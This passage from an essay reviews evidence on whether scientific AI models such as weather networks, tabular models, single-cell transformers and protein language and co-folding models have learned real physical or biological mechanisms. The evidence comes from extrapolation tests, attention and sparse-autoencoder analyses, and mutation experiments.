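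The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean are more informative. Although their data for that ocean had the same gap, they still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, so they must have applied what they had learned from the other ocean. All the networks had also trained on winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but those didn't help because, Sun and colleagues explain, different processes drive them. This suggests that the network groups storms by how they develop rather than by location or pressure alone.

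*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for rain. GraphCast predicted over 50 millimetres in 12 hours for the Dubai storm of April 2024, although the most in its training data for that area was 33. When the researchers trained it further on data that capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres, its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30. They speculate that similar storms in distant regions produce similar activations, so the network represents a record storm for Dubai much like storms it was trained on elsewhere. Researchers could test this by comparing the activations.

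FourCastNet's forecasts also broke a physical rule. Around the centre of a tropical cyclone, the pressure pulls air inwards, and the air's curved path and the Earth's rotation balance that pull:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed and $f$ the strength of the rotation effect. The training data obey this balance. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not, and networks trained on the complete record did no better than those without strong storms. A network can thus forecast a storm's pressure fairly well without keeping its wind and pressure consistent. Pangu-Weather's success with the balance of wind and pressure doesn't contradict this, since it is a different network and the test concerned a much larger area.

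Newer systems forecast cyclones better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that WeatherNext Cyclones, whose training data included a dedicated cyclone database, predicts intensity better than specialised models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of three recent models and 178 cyclones, also finds several improvements. These results measure accuracy on storms in general. Showing whether these systems can extrapolate to strong storms would require training them without such storms.

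### Laws without units

Units offer a further test. The time a pendulum takes to swing could depend on its mass in kilograms, its length $L$ in metres and gravity $g$ in metres per second squared. For small swings, the only combination of these that gives a time is

$$T = C\sqrt{L/g},$$

so a physicist who has never seen a pendulum needs to find only the constant $C$. In general, a law with $n$ variables and $k$ independent units reduces to a function of $n-k$ combinations without units. For the pendulum's three inputs, $n-k$ is zero. A model that exploited units should find such problems much easier than others with the same number of variables.

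Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, looked for this advantage in four models that fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. They generated the tables from 316 physical equations. The models predicted the missing values better than six standard methods did. Their errors depended on the number of columns, and the number of unit-free combinations explained little beyond that. TabPFN-3, one of the four, had its largest lead on problems like the pendulum. Tenachi and colleagues attribute this to the simple form of those equations, which are all products of powers.

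The models received only numbers, without units, and a person given the same tables might not have recognised the physics either. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a network could learn to use units. But it shows that very good predictions of physical data don't require this kind of structure. The models also failed on a simpler regularity. Given 200 exact measurements of a swinging spring that gradually comes to rest, they reproduced the swings within the measured period, but beyond it their predictions flattened out within about half a swing.

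## Cell and protein models: biological knowledge and causal regulation

Biologists have no equation describing how a feature for cell division should behave, so researchers check models of cells and proteins against databases of known biology and against experiments. The databases are incomplete, and many of their entries record which genes or proteins are associated but not which one acts on the other.

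### Genes that rise together

A cell copies genes into RNA, and a gene's expression is the amount of RNA the cell has made from it. Some proteins, called transcription factors, raise or lower the expression of other genes. A biologist who knows which genes a factor regulates can predict the effects of a drug that blocks that factor.

Suppose a researcher measures two genes in three liver cells and three blood cells:

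| Gene | Liver 1 | Liver 2 | Liver 3 | Blood 1 | Blood 2 | Blood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Across all six cells, the correlation between the genes is 0.92. A may regulate B, or both may be more active in the liver. Here the correlation is zero within each cell type, so cell type explains the overall correlation. In real data, genes often remain correlated within a type because the cells also differ in unrecorded ways, such as how close they are to dividing.

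An experiment can distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher uses CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) to suppress gene A's expression, then measures gene B's. If B's expression changes, A affects it, directly or through other genes. The training data for a model trained on undisturbed cells contains no such experiments. The model can predict one gene's expression from the others using co-expression that has either explanation, and the loss doesn't favour co-expression that comes from regulation.

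### Attention as a map of regulation

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on about 30 million and 33 million cells, with genes as tokens. Their attention assigns a weight to each pair of genes, and some researchers have read a high weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this reading with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests.

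Most of the results are AUROC values (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose two genes changed after a knockdown and three did not. The changed genes score 0.9 and 0.4, and the others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The changed gene scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a changed and an unchanged gene, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and ranking every changed gene above every unchanged one gives 1.

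Geneformer's attention matches known biology. Its first-layer weights predicted protein interactions with an AUROC of 0.64. In a late layer, the weights predicted entries in TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their target genes, with an AUROC of 0.75. It is unclear how much of the TRRUST match comes merely from gene expression levels. Kendiukhov's preprint reports in one analysis that correcting for expression removed about 76 per cent of the match above chance, but elsewhere it reports that 97 per cent survived.

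The main test used CRISPRi experiments on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. For each of 280 knocked-down genes, Kendiukhov used the attention weights to predict which other genes would change. The AUROC was 0.704, practically the same as for plain correlation (0.703). Three properties of single genes did much better, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88: average expression, variance and dropout rate (the share of cells where the measurement found none of the gene's RNA).

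A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene a researcher knocks down, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. Variance presumably does well because some genes change after almost any disturbance. A high AUROC on this test therefore doesn't require knowledge of regulation, and the comparison alone can't show that attention lacks such knowledge.

A better test is whether attention improves predictions based on the three simple properties. Together they reached 0.895, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. Kendiukhov also compared each changed gene with unchanged genes that had similar values for all three. Attention still distinguished them slightly, with an AUROC of 0.609, but again added nothing to the prediction. If the matched genes had been alike in the three properties, attention should have improved the prediction, so the matching probably left some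 differences.

In retinal cells, attention outperformed correlation (AUROC 0.747 against 0.658). But variance alone reached 0.866, and adding attention to the three properties raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. The attention weights therefore seem to add almost no information about which genes will respond to a particular knockdown.

### Switching off the regulatory heads

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST and switched off those that matched best. Without the top 50, the AUROC for predicting knockdown effects was 0.701 instead of 0.704, not a significant difference. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads make no causal contribution to predicting knockdown effects.

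Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation, but the order of the layers may be a simpler explanation. The starting AUROC of 0.704 comes from the attention weights in layer 13. If Kendiukhov measured those weights again after each ablation, switching off heads in later layers could not have changed them, because the network computes layer 13 first. Many of the top-ranked heads are probably in the late layers, which match TRRUST best, while the random heads come from all 18 layers. The order of the layers would also explain why switching off every head in layer 14 left the AUROC exactly the same.

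Switching off the heads that matched TRRUST changed the model's own output 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov reports this to show that the interventions worked. The result also means the model uses these heads for something, even if the AUROC for knockdowns doesn't depend on them.

### An atlas of features in cell models

The models might still represent regulation outside their attention weights. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the strongest activations and checked whether unusually many of them shared an entry in any of five databases. Depending on the model and layer, 29 to 59 per cent of the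 features matched at least one entry, such as cell division or DNA repair.

Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so a model that had learned only co-expression would also have many such features. The match is good evidence of organised biological knowledge but provides little evidence about regulation.

Geneformer also uses at least some of these features. Kendiukhov removed 50 of them, one at a time, and compared the effect on genes from the feature's own pathway with the effect on all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, so removing a feature for cell division, for example, would typically disturb the predictions for cell-division genes more than twice as much as those for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which means no specific effect. But Kendiukhov no longer had the real expression values for the scGPT experiment and gave every gene the value 1,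 so the result is hard to interpret.

Kendiukhov looked for regulation by running cells with knocked-down genes through Geneformer. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature. Kendiukhov then tested 48 transcription factors with targets in TRRUST and found that the features that changed were associated with those targets for only three of the factors (6.2 per cent).

The autoencoder had been trained only on leukaemia cells, which might have limited what it could find. A second one, also trained on immune, kidney and lung cells, raised the count to five of 48, or 10.4 per cent. None of the three factors from the first test was among the five. Even these few matches may be due to chance, because one would expect at least some to appear in both tests if they reflected knowledge of regulation.

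Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the method. That is plausible given what the model was trained on, but the test was hard to pass. On average, fewer than three features responded to a knockdown, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. Running the same test on the measured expression would help. If the genes that changed after a knockdown also rarely match TRRUST, even a model with perfect knowledge of regulation would score low.

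Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen is the sole author of both preprints, so the atlas does not independently confirm the results on attention. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite another study in which such models predicted the effects of perturbations no better than simpler baselines did. This agrees with Kendiukhov's conclusion, but it concerns the models' outputs, and someone else would still have to repeat the experiments on attention and features.

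### Binding sites and motifs in a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. ESM-2 is a transformer that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million weights, and compared the features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. The labels include binding sites and recurring patterns called motifs.

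They counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5. This score combines precision $P$, the share of a feature's activations that fall on the labelled region, with recall $R$, the share of the labelled cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One feature was active on just two amino acids in each of 45 enzymes called tyrosine recombinases, and nowhere else. Its precision was perfect, but each labelled region is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covered only 1.1 per cent of the labelled amino acids and its F1 score would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raises the score to 1. This is sensible for finding such enzymes, but it names a feature after a whole region when the feature responds only to a short pattern of amino acids.

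In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a label, compared with at most 46 of the model's individual neurons. This is partly because the autoencoder has 10,240 features, while each layer has only 320 neurons. Still, 25 per cent of the features matched a label, compared with at most 14 per cent of the neurons. The features also matched 143 different biological labels, compared with 15 for the neurons.

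To guard against chance matches, Simon and Zou counted only features that passed on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. To guard against structure already present in the input, they repeated the analysis on an ESM-2 with shuffled weights. That network had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a biological label. This result separates trained from random weights much more clearly than Heap and colleagues' explanation scores did for language models. Training evidently gave ESM-2 something that corresponds to binding sites and motifs.

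The evidence that ESM-2 uses these features is narrower. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features responded to this pattern. Simon and Zou gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then strengthened one of these features only at the glycine. The model became more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position too. Features for glycine in general had no such effect on the hidden position. This shows that the model uses the collagen features to continue the pattern, but not that it uses binding-site features in a similar way.

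Later work has made such catalogues much larger. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion weights. A language model described all 16,384 of the autoencoder's features and assigned 2,984 of them to sites where other molecules bind.

### Structure from evolutionary statistics

ESMFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence with the help of ESM-2. ESM-2 may have learned how physical forces fold a chain, or it may draw on statistical patterns across related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together over millions of years, so these patterns reveal many of the contacts.

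Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, compared three possible explanations of what ESM-2 had learned: the physics of folding, statistics for each protein family as a whole, or statistics for pairs of short motifs.

As evidence against the models having learned physics, Zhang and colleagues collected 18 natural protein variants that lack part of the usual chain. One is a version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, that lacks two of its helices. ESMFold, OmegaFold and AlphaFold 2 all predicted that the rest of the protein would keep its normal shape to within about an ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre). That shape would expose water-repelling amino acids that the missing helices normally cover, so the fragment would more likely unfold. Zhang and colleagues concede that they have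 no measured structures for these variants.

Next, they extracted the contacts from ESM-2. They changed each amino acid in a protein to every other kind and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at all other positions. If changing position 20 strongly shifts the predictions for position 90, the two positions are linked in the model. Across 1,431 proteins, 80 per cent of the strongest links between distant positions were real contacts. The figure was 67 per cent for a standard statistical model fitted separately to each protein's relatives.

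To test whether the model recognises whole protein families or pairs of motifs, they hid an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the neighbours of the two segments was about three times as effective as revealing random positions, whereas a model that had to recognise the whole protein should benefit about equally from amino acids anywhere in the chain. For segments close together in the chain, about 16 neighbours on each side were enough to recover half of the contacts. The change was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side, but predicted the full contact when 14 were visible.

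A rough calculation also favours the motifs. There are about 20,000 protein families. With an average length of 256, a protein has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 combinations of amino acids. Storing statistics on all of them would take

$$20{,}000 \times 32{,}640 \times 400 \approx 261 \text{ billion}$$

numbers. If each position has only about four contacts, 512 pairs per protein matter and the total falls to about 4 billion. ESM-2 stops improving much at around 3 billion weights. Sharing motifs between families would save further space.

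Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that ESM-2 also stores some complete folds. But if they are right, ESM-2 combines stored pieces rather than calculating how a chain folds. This is still more than surface prediction, because the contacts are real and explain why the amino acids vary together. On Grimm's account, the model would grasp some of the connections within a protein but not why the connected parts attract each other, so it would have little basis for a prediction when half of a contact is missing, as in the myoglobin variant.

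### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, which is useful in drug design. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 by ruining the binding site. The protein CDK2 binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in three ways, and used physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would still be bound:

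| Replacement | Bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the binding site |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | ATP fully in the site for two models, shifted for the others |
| Amino acids with very different properties | 0% | ATP still in the site |

The glycine test is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because their prediction that ATP can stay bound was correct. In the simulation, ATP was still bound 42 per cent of the time. The predictions for the other two replacements can't be defended this way, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The result was similar for another protein, MEK1, that was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes altered in the same three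 ways. Where it had originally placed the small molecule correctly, it kept the same placement more than half the time.

The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one that had three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the site, but the other two hardly moved it. When they attached small methyl groups to a sugar, Chai-1 placed it outside the site after the first one. Masters and colleagues call this the expected response, but in their simulation the sugar was still bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and fell to 6 per cent only with the second, so a prediction can change in the right direction for the wrong reason.

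These tests measure behaviour, and the networks may fail them because they lack the physics or because they have some of it but rely on other evidence. Most of these models take as input both the protein's sequence and a list of related proteins found by a database search. Masters and colleagues point out that the search probably returns the same relatives after 11 mutations, so most of the input still describes an intact binding site.

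Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) report results consistent with this explanation in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They changed up to 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing the most disruptive replacements. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold on average when 40 per cent of the amino acids had changed. ESMFold, which doesn't use a list of related proteins, departed from its original predictions after far fewer changes. It is unknown whether its new predictions are correct, and the two systems differ in other ways.

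The same study includes 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch to another fold after particular mutations. AlphaFold 3 largely kept the original fold for these too. This is better evidence of a failure than the results for mutations that were only expected to be disruptive, because here the correct fold is known from experiments.

An intervention could show whether the model lacks the physics or has learned it but relies on related sequences instead. A researcher could supply the altered sequence without its relatives, or replace the activations that carry information about them, and see whether the model then places the small molecule outside the site. *Boltz-1 as a force field* examines another possibility, that the training objectives and design of co-folding models make physical laws hard for them to learn.

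### Whether a feature explains the model or the world

Posner and colleagues argue from cases like these that interpretability explains the model, not the world. They accept that autoencoders have found known biological concepts in protein models, but contrast this with the results on single-cell models and planetary orbits. If a network hasn't learned the mechanism behind its data, they argue, no method can extract that mechanism from it. They therefore want training itself to favour reusable mechanisms, each consisting of some variables and a rule for how they change.

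The distinction holds even for a perfect interpretation. Suppose one laboratory processes all the liver samples in a dataset, and its equipment slightly damages the cells. A network trained on that dataset may learn to associate liver samples with active damage-repair genes. A researcher who finds this association in the network has described the network accurately, but she would be wrong to report it as a fact about livers.

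Interpretation can still be useful for science, because what a researcher finds in a model can serve as a hypothesis about the world, which she can then test by other means. Posner and colleagues are too pessimistic if they mean that ordinary training never produces a mechanism worth extracting. Nanda and colleagues recovered a general method from the network that learned modular addition, which was trained only to give correct answers. Posner and colleagues could reply that this network generalised only with a penalty on large weights, which is a mild version of the pressure they recommend. Both sides could then agree that whether a model learns such a mechanism depends on the training and the domain.

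### What a laboratory experiment could confirm

The best reply to Posner and colleagues would be a feature that researchers found in a model and then confirmed in a laboratory. InterPLM partly meets this standard. One feature activated strongly on a motif called the Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins with high activation had the corresponding Swiss-Prot label. Another database, InterPro, records a Nudix motif in the remaining protein, so the feature had identified a label missing from Swiss-Prot but not a motif new to biology.

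Another feature led to a less certain prediction. It responded to amino acids around the binding sites of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Only one of these proteins had labels for where the sugar compound and a magnesium ion bind. Simon and Zou used those labels to suggest binding sites in the others, and they say the suggested sites need further validation.

To test the suggestion, a biologist could replace the amino acids at the proposed site and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar. If it stops binding but still folds normally, she has good evidence that the sugar binds at that site. This evidence is about the enzyme and doesn't depend on how anyone found the site.

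She would learn less about ESM-2 from the same experiment. The result would support premise 2, because the feature would have tracked a binding site in a protein where no label could have guided the interpretation. It wouldn't show that the model uses the feature or represents anything about why the sugar binds. Stored statistics on motifs could be enough to identify the site, since binding sites change little in evolution. A biologist might have proposed the same sites by comparing the enzymes' sequences directly, without a neural network.

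A failed experiment would be just as ambiguous. If the enzyme still bound the sugar, the proposed site would probably be wrong, but the feature might still respond to the pattern Simon and Zou described, because some proteins keep a motif after it has lost its function.

A researcher could test the biology and the model together by ranking many mutations by how much each one weakens the feature, then measuring how much each one weakens binding. Some should be combinations that don't occur in nature, for which evolutionary statistics offer little guidance. If the feature's ranking matched the measured one even for these combinations, and matched it better than a ranking from sequence comparison alone, the feature would probably capture something about binding itself. The researcher would still need to intervene on the feature to show that ESM-2 uses it.
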